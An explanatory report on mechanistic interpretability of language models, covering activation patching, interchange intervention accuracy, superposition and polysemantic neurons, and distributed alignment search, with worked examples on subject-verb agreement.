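# Mismatch between the units searched and the causal variables sought inside neural networks

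## Units, variables and the interventions that connect them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network turn its input into its output. Researchers often suppose that a network computes some intermediate quantity on the way to its answer, then search for where the network represents that quantity. They usually change one internal part, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes as they predicted. They must first decide what counts as one part, such as a whole layer, a single neuron, or a direction involving hundreds of neurons, and that decision limits what the search can find.

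### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and each layer computes new vectors and adds them to the old ones. The running total at each token, the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel.

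Attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) both add vectors to the stream. Each token has its own column of vectors, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that only the heads move information between columns. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve per layer. An MLP works on one token's column at a time. Each of its hidden neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

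"Neuron" can also mean any single coordinate of any activation vector, including the residual stream. The early studies described below patched neurons in this wider sense.

Layers, heads and neurons come with the network, so a researcher can simply list them. Other units exist only once someone has trained a procedure to find them. Take a weighted mix of neurons,

$$d = \alpha h_1 + \beta h_2 + \dots$$

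where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are neuron activations. This is a direction in activation space, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ appear nowhere in the network itself. One or more such directions span a subspace. Learned features are also directions, usually from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a few active items from a large dictionary.

### A variable to look for

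In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with the head noun of its subject, as in "the key to the cabinets *is*" and "the keys to the cabinet *are*". A noun in between can have a different number from the head noun, and linguists call such a noun an attractor. *Under the Hood* (2018) explains that to get the verb right, a language model has to detect the subject's number, retain it across the words in between, and work out which noun belongs to which verb.

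A hypothesised variable is a quantity that a researcher supposes the network computes and uses. One example is the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, which is either singular or plural. Under this hypothesis, the input sets the number, and the number is the only property of the subject that affects whether the network outputs "is" or "are". Localisation is the further claim that a given unit carries this variable.

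Information can be present in a unit without the network using it, so establishing use requires an intervention. For example, a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) may recover the subject's grammatical number from a vector even though later layers never use that information.

### One patch, step by step

The standard intervention is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a recipe for it, which applies to subject number as follows.

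1. Pick two inputs that differ in number and as little else as possible. Let the base be "The key" and the source "The keys".
2. Run the network on the source and save the activation of one unit, say neuron 300 of layer 6 at the noun.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite that neuron with the saved value. All later layers compute as usual from the altered state.
4. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run on the base.
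5. Do the same for the next unit.

Patching from "The keys" holds the noun fixed and varies only its number. Setting neurons to zero instead would pick out any neuron that helps with the task. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Removing it may well lower the probability of "is", even though the neuron has no general role in agreement.

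For the comparison in step 4, Heimersheim and Nanda put most trust in the logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that the network assigns to possible next words before it converts them to probabilities, and the metric $m$ here is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". Write $x$ for the base, $x'$ for the source, and $z'$ for the value that unit $Z$ takes on the source. Then

$$\text{TE} = m(x') - m(x), \qquad \text{IE}(Z) = m\big(x \mid do(Z = z')\big) - m(x).$$

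The total effect (TE) is the change in $m$ when the whole input changes. The indirect effect (IE) is the change in $m$ when only the unit changes. The notation *do* marks a value that the experimenter imposes. In an invented example, $m$ is +3 on "The key", −3 on "The keys" and +2.4 on "The key" after the patch. The total effect is then −6 and the indirect effect is −0.6, a tenth of the total. A unit that passes on an effect from input to output is called a mediator.

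Some studies divide an intervention's effect by the baseline value. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias this way in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, using the ratio $y = p(\text{he})/p(\text{she})$. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the same measure to subject number in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* and found total effects for GPT-2 of 1,000 to 5,000 when the verb directly followed its subject.

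An effect size has a weakness, though. A patch that merely damages the network also drags the logit difference towards zero, and can pass for a patch that changed the subject's number. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a stricter test, because it asks whether the output is the one that the hypothesis predicts. For a set $P$ of pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\, N_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) = H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) \,\big].$$

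Here $N$ is the network with unit $Z$ patched from the source, $H$ is the hypothesised causal model with its variable $V$ set to the source's value, and the bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that this measure reduces to ordinary accuracy when every source equals its base. The difference between IIA and accuracy can be large. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that is right on all four of its possible inputs, but gives the wrong output for six of the 32 possible patches across two hypothesised variables, so its IIA is 81.25%.

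The score can mislead in two ways. First, if half the pairs match in grammatical number and the network always agrees its verbs correctly, a unit with no influence still scores 50%, because the right prediction for those pairs is that nothing changes. Second, a single average does not show where the failures lie. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses this problem by sorting inputs into groups on which the hypothesis holds exactly.

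The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Noising puts a value from a corrupted run into a clean run, which shows the behaviour of interest, and tests whether the unit was necessary to maintain that behaviour. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run and tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests can give different results. If a later component needs correct signals from both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. If either signal is enough, noising A alone has no effect because B still supplies the signal, but denoising A fully restores the behaviour. A null result for A may therefore only mean that the experimenter patched in the direction that couldn't reveal its role.

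### How the search for mediators arose

In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published work on backpropagation using networks small enough that they could inspect every unit and weight and say what it did. In the same year, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described distributed representations, in which each concept involves many neurons and each neuron is involved in many concepts. The difficulty this report examines was therefore apparent from the start, though it caused little trouble while networks were small.

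When large pretrained models arrived, researchers came to rely for some years mostly on probes, which can show that a network encodes information but not that it uses it. Only a few studies, *Under the Hood* among them, also altered internal states. Vig and colleagues then made the search systematic by using causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, to compute the indirect effects of individual neurons and attention heads. The effects were concentrated in a small share of these units. In GPT-2 small, patching ten heads together matched the effect of patching all 144, and patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them.

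Vig and colleagues found that the indirect effects of single neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, against 112.3 when they patched all neurons at once. They read this as synergy between neurons, but some of the gap must come from their ratio measure. If each neuron added a little to the logarithm of the ratio, with no interaction, the effects would multiply. An effect of 112.3 corresponds to a ratio of 113.3, whose natural logarithm is only about 4.7, close to the sum for single neurons. This comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over many prompts. Either way, a ranking of single units on this scale is a poor guide to what those units do as a group.

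Finlayson and colleagues applied the method of Vig and colleagues to subject-verb agreement. They found neurons with clear effects, but attention heads gave no consistent, interpretable result. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) later traced agreement to one head in layer 13 that writes the subject's number along a single direction, which later MLP neurons read. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also reports a single head in layer 13 that transports number, in the model Pythia-1b. Neither study repeats the GPT-2 experiment, so they don't contradict its result. The earlier method may also have missed such a head because it patches attention weights, which set how much the head draws from each token. If a head attends to "key" and "keys" with the same weights and differs only in what it copies, patching the weights would not reveal its effect.

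The field moved from single neurons to subspaces. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, trained a series of linear probes on BERT, a 2018 Google model, to find eight directions in its 768-dimensional activation space that separate singular from plural subjects. They then pushed activations to the opposite side along those directions. BERT had chosen the correct verb form 91.7% of the time, but when they altered every token position at layer 8, it chose the wrong form 84.6% of the time. Earlier interventions of this kind had mostly left behaviour intact. The push placed activations four times as far out on the opposite side as they had started, so the result is stronger evidence that these directions control the verb than evidence of the values BERT normally uses. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains the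 subspace directly for the effect that the hypothesis predicts. SAE features let researchers search without naming a variable beforehand.

### What each kind of unit is good for

Mueller and colleagues organise the whole field by its units. The table condenses their comparison.

| Unit | How to search | Strengths | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers, and the attention or MLP block within one | Try every one | Few in number; broad coverage | Hold too much to explain a behaviour |
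| Neurons and attention heads | Try every one; use shortcuts for sets | Native to the network; fairly fine | Often polysemantic (involved in several unrelated things); too many possible sets |
| Subspaces | Train on paired inputs, given a hypothesis | Can capture a variable shared among neurons | Need a hypothesis and careful data; training may add what it then finds |
| Learned features | Train a dictionary, then score its items | No prior hypothesis; easier to interpret | Imperfect copy of the activations; may not match what the network uses |

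The first row has a catch. All information must pass through a layer's output, so patching that output at every token position gives the same result as changing the input. The patch "succeeds" at every layer and localises nothing. (Whole-state patching, which copies the entire vector at a chosen site, becomes informative when the site is a single token position.)

Researchers use shortcuts and trained modules largely because there are too many candidates to test exhaustively. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 144 heads and, taking one vector per layer, 9,216 neurons at each position. Testing each of these individually is feasible, but testing every set of neurons would take $2^{9216}$ runs, a number with more than 2,700 digits, and there are infinitely many directions. Training a module to search introduces the risk that it learns the variable itself instead of finding it in the network.

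In their survey, Mueller and colleagues suggest choosing units according to the goal. They recommend learned features for explaining a behaviour without a prior theory, and subspaces for testing a definite hypothesis. Layers, heads or neurons may be enough for finding a place to edit. They offer these pairings as hypotheses based on recent evidence, and note that most studies compare a method only with others that use the same kind of unit.

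### Where units and variables can part ways

In every one of these searches the researcher fixes the type of unit first, and the search then ranks units of that type. Nothing in the training of a language model guarantees that subject number will occupy exactly one of them. The network learned to predict text, and any arrangement that gets the verb right serves that purpose equally well. The variable and the units can fail to match in five ways:

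- The unit holds more than the variable, as when a head that carries subject number also carries other facts about the noun, and a patch swaps them all.
- The variable lies at an angle to the units, so that each neuron holds a small share of it and no single neuron holds it cleanly.
- The variable is spread over many units, perhaps heads in several layers, and patching one leaves the others to supply the old value.
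- The units split the variable, as when a dictionary has one feature for plural animals and another for plural tools but none for "plural".
- The variable itself is ill-chosen, because the network computes something coarser or finer than "the subject is plural", and no unit of any type would match it.

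## When one unit carries several variables

If an attention head passes on both a noun's identity and its grammatical number, patching the head's output from "The dogs" into "The key" transfers both. A change in the model's prediction from "is" to "are" shows only that number was among the variables transferred. Larger units carry more variables, and the largest in common use is the output of a whole layer at every token position.

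### Copying a whole layer

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a short proof that a patch of that size always reproduces the total effect. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the input into the layer's vectors, and $g$ the part that turns those vectors into the metric, so that $m(x) = g(f(x))$. Patching the whole layer replaces $f(x)$ with $f(x')$, and therefore

$$\text{IE} = g(f(x')) - g(f(x)) = m(x') - m(x) = \text{TE}.$$

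The proof requires that $g$ depend on the input only through that layer. In a transformer, this holds if each block reads only the previous block's output and the two inputs have the same length, aligned positions and the same padding. Such a patch therefore succeeds at every layer, however the two inputs differ, so its success doesn't show where any variable is located.

Tanyel and Ayvaz call such a site a complete cut. The final layer's output at the last position is also a complete cut, because only a normalisation step and the conversion to logits follow it. Patching there therefore succeeds automatically, even when a researcher patches only one position at a time.

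The proof fails at other single positions because $g$ also depends on the remaining positions, which still hold values from the base. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and a source that differs from it in the adjective and the verb. At layer 2, patching either word alone changed the answer about half as much as patching the whole layer. At layer 10, patching the verb produced only 0.09 of the total effect, because the network gradually moves the sentiment from those two words to the last word of the prompt. A result that varies like this across positions and layers does provide some evidence of where the network holds the sentiment.

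However, these single-position effects can't be treated as percentages of a fixed total. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the adjective and verb positions together in Pythia-410m, they got 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. Evidently, a run that mixes base and source states can change the output more than the source input does. Of the seven models they tested this way, only Pythia-410m exceeded 100%.

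Narrowing the site to one position also does not separate the variables within that position's vector. The vector at "keys" can represent much about the word besides its grammatical number.

### A unit with two variables

Suppose that unit $Z$ carries two binary variables, $V$ and $W$, and that the network's output reports both. The base has values $(v, w)$ and the source has $(v', w')$. Patching $Z$ moves both variables, so the output becomes $(v', w')$. The hypothesis "$Z$ is $V$" predicts $(v', w)$, because on that hypothesis $W$ sits elsewhere and keeps its base value. The output and the prediction agree exactly when $w = w'$, so

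$$\text{IIA} = P(w = w').$$

If every test pair differs only in $V$, the score is 100%. If $V$ and $W$ vary independently and each value is equally likely, $w$ matches $w'$ in half the pairs and the score is 50%. The network and the unit are the same in both cases, so the difference in score comes only from the choice of pairs. If $W$ happens to match in nine pairs out of ten, the hypothesis scores 90%, which could easily be mistaken for a good localisation with a little noise.

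A score of 50% is also hard to interpret. The table shows, for units with different contents, whether the hypothesis "this unit is $V$" predicts the output correctly.

| What differs between base and source | Unit carries only $V$ | Unit carries $V$ and $W$ | Unit carries only $W$ | Unit carries neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only $V$ | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Only $W$ | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
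| Both | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Nothing | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Average over independent pairs | 100% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

A unit that carries both variables gets the same average as a unit that carries neither, but their individual rows differ. Pairs that differ only in $V$ show whether the unit carries $V$, and pairs that differ only in $W$ show whether a patch leaves $W$ unchanged. To support the claim "this unit is $V$", a study needs both kinds of pair, with a separate score for each. Following the usual advice to make the two inputs as similar as possible produces only the first kind.

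The second kind of pair works only if the measured output depends on $W$. Suppose $V$ is the grammatical number of the subject, $W$ is the choice of noun, and the metric compares "is" with "are". A unit that carries both variables will score 100% on every kind of pair, because the metric doesn't measure changes of noun. To detect that the unit also carries $W$, the researcher has to look at another part of the output, for example by checking whether a patch from "The dogs" into "The key" makes the network favour "barking" over "missing" as well as "are" over "is".

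CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, has this feature. Its six number-agreement tasks change the noun along with its number, for instance by pairing "senators" with "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed. They also tested changing only the noun, which moved the output by an average of 0.00 of the total effect. The change of noun therefore evidently doesn't distort the number scores, but those scores also couldn't show whether a patch had moved the noun. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that even their number-only pairs can't separate number from some feature of the plural form itself. Irregular plurals such as "men" would at least rule out the suffix "-s". Researchers can only vary the alternatives they think of, so a good score shows only that the unit is free of the particular $W$s in the test.

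### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers first encountered this problem in individual neurons. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in Google's 2014 image model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The standard explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic studied this in toy models, small networks trained on synthetic data. Each network had to compress a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then recover the list as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were sparse, meaning each was usually absent, the networks learned to store more features than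 $h$ had dimensions.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a network that represents five features with two neurons. The features can be drawn as arrows of length 1 in the plane of the two neurons, 72° apart. When one feature is active, reading along its own arrow gives 1, reading along either neighbouring arrow gives $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, and reading along the other two gives −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and applying the ReLU removes all the false readings. But when two features that aren't neighbours are active together, their sum is an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly at the feature between them, so the output shows that third feature and misses the two real ones. In the essay's version, "dog" and "heart" together might come out as "apple". If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, any given pair coincides on one input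 in 10,000, which may be an acceptable error rate in exchange for three extra features.

Suppose the first arrow lies along the first neuron's axis. That neuron's activation is then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 or 0.31, depending on which feature is active. The neuron helps represent all five features, so patching it disturbs the reading of each one.

Researchers now disagree about how often one unit carries several variables in real networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its best examples, some of which he had helped to publish. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, that it also fires for fox faces and the corners of pool tables, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision two weeks later clarified that the neuron does detect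 cats and cars, which share the V shape. Cammarata attributes most remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related features during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his estimate as about 70% of 500 sampled neurons, whereas his 2023 project had interpreted 1.7% of the model's neurons. The commentary *I Can See Everything* cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models, and Cammarata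 himself writes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one still counts and on what one regards as a single thing. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

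A follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single mode of computation or one with far more causal importance than the others, though some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Another follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

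For patching, it matters whether a unit carries several variables on the same input or on different inputs. Even if the cat-and-car neuron had two unrelated meanings, it would behave like a pure "cat" neuron in any experiment that used only pictures of cats and dogs. The patches would succeed, but the label "cat" would fail on pictures of cars. In the two-variable example, the unit carries $V$ and $W$ on the same input. This is hard for an MLP neuron, whose output is a single number that scales one fixed vector. An attention head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, so it can easily carry several variables on the same input.

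### Inside one attention head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tried to take such heads apart. A head's query-key matrix sets its attention weights, and its output-value matrix sets what it writes to the residual stream. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top,$$

in which each piece reads one direction and writes one direction, the directions are at right angles to each other, and $\sigma_k$ gives the size of the piece. For GPT-2 small this yields 64 pieces per query-key matrix and 65 per output-value matrix.

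Ahmad and colleagues then gave each piece a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and kept the network's weights fixed. They trained the masks to keep the output distribution close to the original while penalising the sum of the masks, so that the masks on pieces the task didn't need would fall towards zero. In the output-value and MLP matrices, a masked piece received its input from a corrupted prompt instead of the clean one, much as in noising. In the query-key matrices, they removed masked pieces entirely.

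One task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The masks kept about 9% of the pieces, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. On a task that asks for the right pronoun after a sentence about David or Mary, the masks kept about 3%, and accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.75. So a small part of each component is enough to preserve most of the model's accuracy on a given task.

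Head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6) was already well known from IOI as a "name mover", a head that attends to names and copies them. Ahmad and colleagues describe three pieces of its query-key matrix:

| Piece | Suggested function | Evidence | Mask on IOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Detects the start of the text | First token scores 20–25 times higher than later ones | 0.53 |
| 7 | Separates names from actions | Names average +3.52, actions −4.44 | 0.64 |
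| 28 | Marks salient names | "Kevin" scores 5.22 at first mention, 2.07 at second | 0.97 |

The labels come from reading these scores on example prompts. Piece 7 separates its two groups cleanly, but the label for piece 28 fits less well because the word "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, above the second mention of "Kevin".

A high attention score also doesn't show that the model uses a piece. Another task has the model complete prompts such as "from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. In head 9.1, piece 26 gave its highest attention to the relevant year in 90.9% of prompts, but its learned mask was only about 0.00003. The masks kept five other pieces of the same head that attend to the year, so piece 26 may have been redundant.

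Ahmad and colleagues made causal swaps only on output-value pieces connected with gender in heads other than 9.6. They did not test the three pieces of head 9.6 this way. They replaced each piece's activation with the average from prompts of the opposite gender, and added the difference to the residual stream just before the output. On "he" prompts, this moved the logit difference from +2.53 in favour of "he" to −1.10, and 83.5% of the "he" predictions became "she". On "she" prompts, only 4.7% of predictions became "he". Doubling the size of the change raised the two rates to 100% and 67%, and multiplying it by five raised both to 100%. The swaps at normal size are the best evidence about what the model does by itself, and they work well from "he" to "she" but poorly from "she" to "he". They say the causal role of each direction is still an open question.

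The study therefore supports the conclusion that head 9.6's query-key matrix contains separable pieces that respond to different properties of the text, and that IOI performance depends on several of them. It doesn't establish that the model uses those pieces as separate variables. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, whether or not the resulting directions match its functions, and Ahmad and colleagues list that match as an assumption they can't yet justify.

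Patching a head that has several functions also does not necessarily transfer several variables. If the base and source start with the same word, piece 1 should contribute much the same to both runs, so copying the head's output would transfer little that depends on it. Piece 28 responds to who is mentioned and in what order, which IOI prompts vary. Setting the whole head to zero, however, would remove all of these functions together.

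### A mixture or a reusable part

A unit that serves several purposes may, however, be doing one general job. We wouldn't call a sorting function polysemantic just because a program uses it on both names and dates. Ahmad and colleagues found that pieces 1 and 7 of head 9.6 behaved the same way across different tasks, and start-of-text detectors turned up in several other heads. Researchers also often find the same heads in circuits for different tasks.

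Shone and Dunlap report that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate the neuron look like an arbitrary mixture, but its output has one function, which is to add "John". An automatically generated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

The claim that a unit does "one general job" is easy to make after the fact, so it needs tests that could prove it wrong, such as predicting new cases. If the InceptionV1 neuron detects V shapes, it should fire for pointed things that are neither cats nor cars, but not for round-faced animals. Hindustan Times reports that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This supports the V-shape description, but a description vague enough to cover anything would also pass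 such a test, which makes Nanda's complaint about loose definitions persuasive.

A second test uses a neuron's connections. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then group its activations into modes according to those circuits. Two uses of a neuron that involve the same earlier and later neurons probably belong to one operation, but the neuron looks more like a mixture if each use has its own.

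The third test patches a head's value from one kind of prompt into another and checks whether the output changes as the general job predicts. A head that copies whichever name it attends to should deliver the source prompt's name in either setting. If the patched value has no effect, or an unrelated one, the two uses probably rely on different contents of the head. This test is weaker for a single neuron, because a neuron adds the same vector whenever it fires. One could also look for a part of the unit that changes $V$ but not $W$. Finding one would favour a mixture, although a learned part can have effects that the whole unit lacks.

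Passing these tests would support the choice of unit, but not necessarily the hypothesis that led the researcher to it. Someone looking for "the author of this Gospel is John" could patch neuron 2760 between prompts about the third and fourth Gospels and get the predicted shift towards "John". Testing the neuron on prompts about password crackers would then show that it carries the broader variable "the next word is John".

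## When the variable lies at an angle to the neurons

A search can test every neuron in a layer and still miss a variable that the layer represents perfectly, even when the layer has only two neurons.

### Two variables in two neurons

Let $V$ and $W$ be independent variables that each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. $V$ could be the grammatical number of the subject, and $W$ whether the subject is a living thing. A layer represents them with two neurons:

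$$n_1 = \frac{V+W}{\sqrt2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{V-W}{\sqrt2}.$$

The next layer can recover $V$ by adding the two neurons' activations and dividing by $\sqrt2$, and $W$ by subtracting the second activation from the first and dividing by $\sqrt2$. Each is a single weighted sum, which layers compute anyway, so the network loses nothing by this arrangement. In the plane of the two neurons, $V$ lies along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $W$ along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, both at 45° to the neurons' axes.

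McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, make the same point about much richer representations. Rotating and stretching a representation can hide its structure from a person who reads the numbers one at a time, but a network can easily undo these changes. The team closely approximated the representations of seven language models with a formula that combines each item with its position and then applies one such transformation.

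Suppose a researcher copies $n_1$ from a source with values $V'$ and $W'$, and leaves $n_2$ alone. The later layers then decode

$$\hat V = \frac{n_1' + n_2}{\sqrt2} = \frac{V+V'}{2} + \frac{W'-W}{2}.$$

If $n_1$ carried $V$, the result would be $V'$. But when $V$ differs between base and source, the first term is zero, and the decoded value depends entirely on $W$:

| Values of $W$ | Share of pairs | Decoded $V$ | Result |
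| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same in base and source | 1/2 | 0 | Tie |
| $W' = V'$ and $W = V$ | 1/4 | $V'$ | Success |
| $W' = V$ and $W = V'$ | 1/4 | $V$ | Failure |

If the network breaks ties at random, the patch succeeds half the time, as it would by chance. Patching $n_2$ only reverses the sign of the second term, so it does no better. Choosing a base and source that differ only in $V$ doesn't help either, because patching either neuron then always produces a tie. Patching both neurons transfers $V$, but it also transfers $W$, so no set of neurons carries $V$ alone.

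Copying the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ replaces $V = (n_1+n_2)/\sqrt2$ with the source's value, $V'$, and leaves the difference $n_1-n_2$ unchanged. The neurons become $(V'+W)/\sqrt2$ and $(V'-W)/\sqrt2$, so the later layers decode $V'$ every time and $W$ keeps its old value.

An average effect size would give a milder verdict on the neurons. Over the pairs that differ in $V$, the average patch moves $\hat V$ halfway from $V$ to $V'$, so each neuron gets credit for half the total effect. With more neurons, however, even this trace fades. Let $V$ lie along a direction $d$ of length 1, and write the activation vector as $h = Vd + r$, where $r$ is everything at right angles to $d$. Patching neuron $i$ alone gives

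$$\hat V = V + d_i^2\,(V'-V) + d_i\,(r_i'-r_i).$$

The shares $d_i^2$ add up to 1. If $d$ is spread evenly over the 768 coordinates of a vector in GPT-2 small, each coordinate accounts for 0.13% of the effect. The last term is interference from everything else in the vector. It shrinks in proportion to $d_i$ rather than $d_i^2$, so it can easily exceed the share due to $V$.

A smaller tilt does less harm. If $V$ lies at an angle $\theta$ to the axis of $n_1$, and $W$ at right angles to $V$, patching $n_1$ on pairs that differ in $V$ gives

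$$\hat V = V'\cos 2\theta + \tfrac12 (W'-W)\sin 2\theta.$$

If the later layers use only the sign of $\hat V$, this patch succeeds on every pair when $\theta$ is below 22.5°, and on three quarters of them when $\theta$ is between 22.5° and 45°. A neuron-level patch can therefore succeed even when the variable lies somewhat off the neuron's axis.

A network that works close to its decision threshold tolerates less tilt. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a two-neuron network that computes "p and q" with a tilt of 20°. Its neurons are $h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q$ and $h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$, and it answers "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. If $h_1$ carried p, patching it from a source in which both p and q are true into a base in which only q is true should change the answer to "true". But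 the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". Rotating the pair of neurons back by 20° makes every patch work, so Geiger and colleagues call the negative result for the neurons spurious. Only this one of the 16 possible combinations of base and source fails, so the IIA for $h_1$ is 94%.

### Training a rotation

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses gradient descent to look for the right direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

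1. Choose a site whose activation $h$ has $D$ numbers, a causal model with a variable $V$, and a number of dimensions $k$ to allot to $V$.
2. Multiply $h$ by an orthogonal matrix $R$, whose rows have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. The product $z = Rh$ expresses the same activation in new coordinates, with all lengths and angles preserved.
3. Run the network on the base and the source, and overwrite the first $k$ coordinates of the base's $z$ with the source's.
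4. Rotate back to neuron coordinates and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Compare the output with the one that the causal model gives when $V$ takes the source's value. Adjust $R$ to reduce the difference, and repeat over many pairs.

If $R_k$ is the first $k$ rows of $R$, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h^* = h(b) + R_k^\top R_k\,\big(h(s) - h(b)\big),$$

and the training loss is

$$L(R) = \sum_{(b,s)} \text{CE}\Big(N_{h \leftarrow h^*}(b),\; H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\Big),$$

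where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the network's output probabilities are from the predicted answer. Training changes only $R$, and the network's own weights stay fixed. In the two-neuron example, $k = 1$ and a first row of $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ make every patch succeed. Ordinary patching of neurons is the special case in which $R$ only reorders them. Since DAS fits $R$ to a set of pairs, it needs a score on other pairs, as in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), which measures accuracy on held-out interventions.

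The researcher still has to choose $k$. If it is too small, part of the variable keeps its old value. If it is too large, the patch can copy other variables too, and at $k = D$ it copies the entire vector. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, note that trying every size for a vector of 1,024 numbers would in principle require 1,024 separate searches. Researchers would have to try only some sizes and might miss the right one. Their variant, Boundless DAS, learns the size along with the rotation. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to copy, and gradually sharpens the weights until each is 0 or 1.

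Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and reports true if both pairs match or neither does. The natural hypothesis has two intermediate variables, each recording whether one pair matches. In a first layer of 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 0.88 with one dimension per variable, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60. Replacing the learned rotation with the closest assignment of whole neurons gave 0.73, so the search had missed better options, and even 0.73 may not be the best that whole neurons can do. The DAS scores were measured on the same pairs used to train it.

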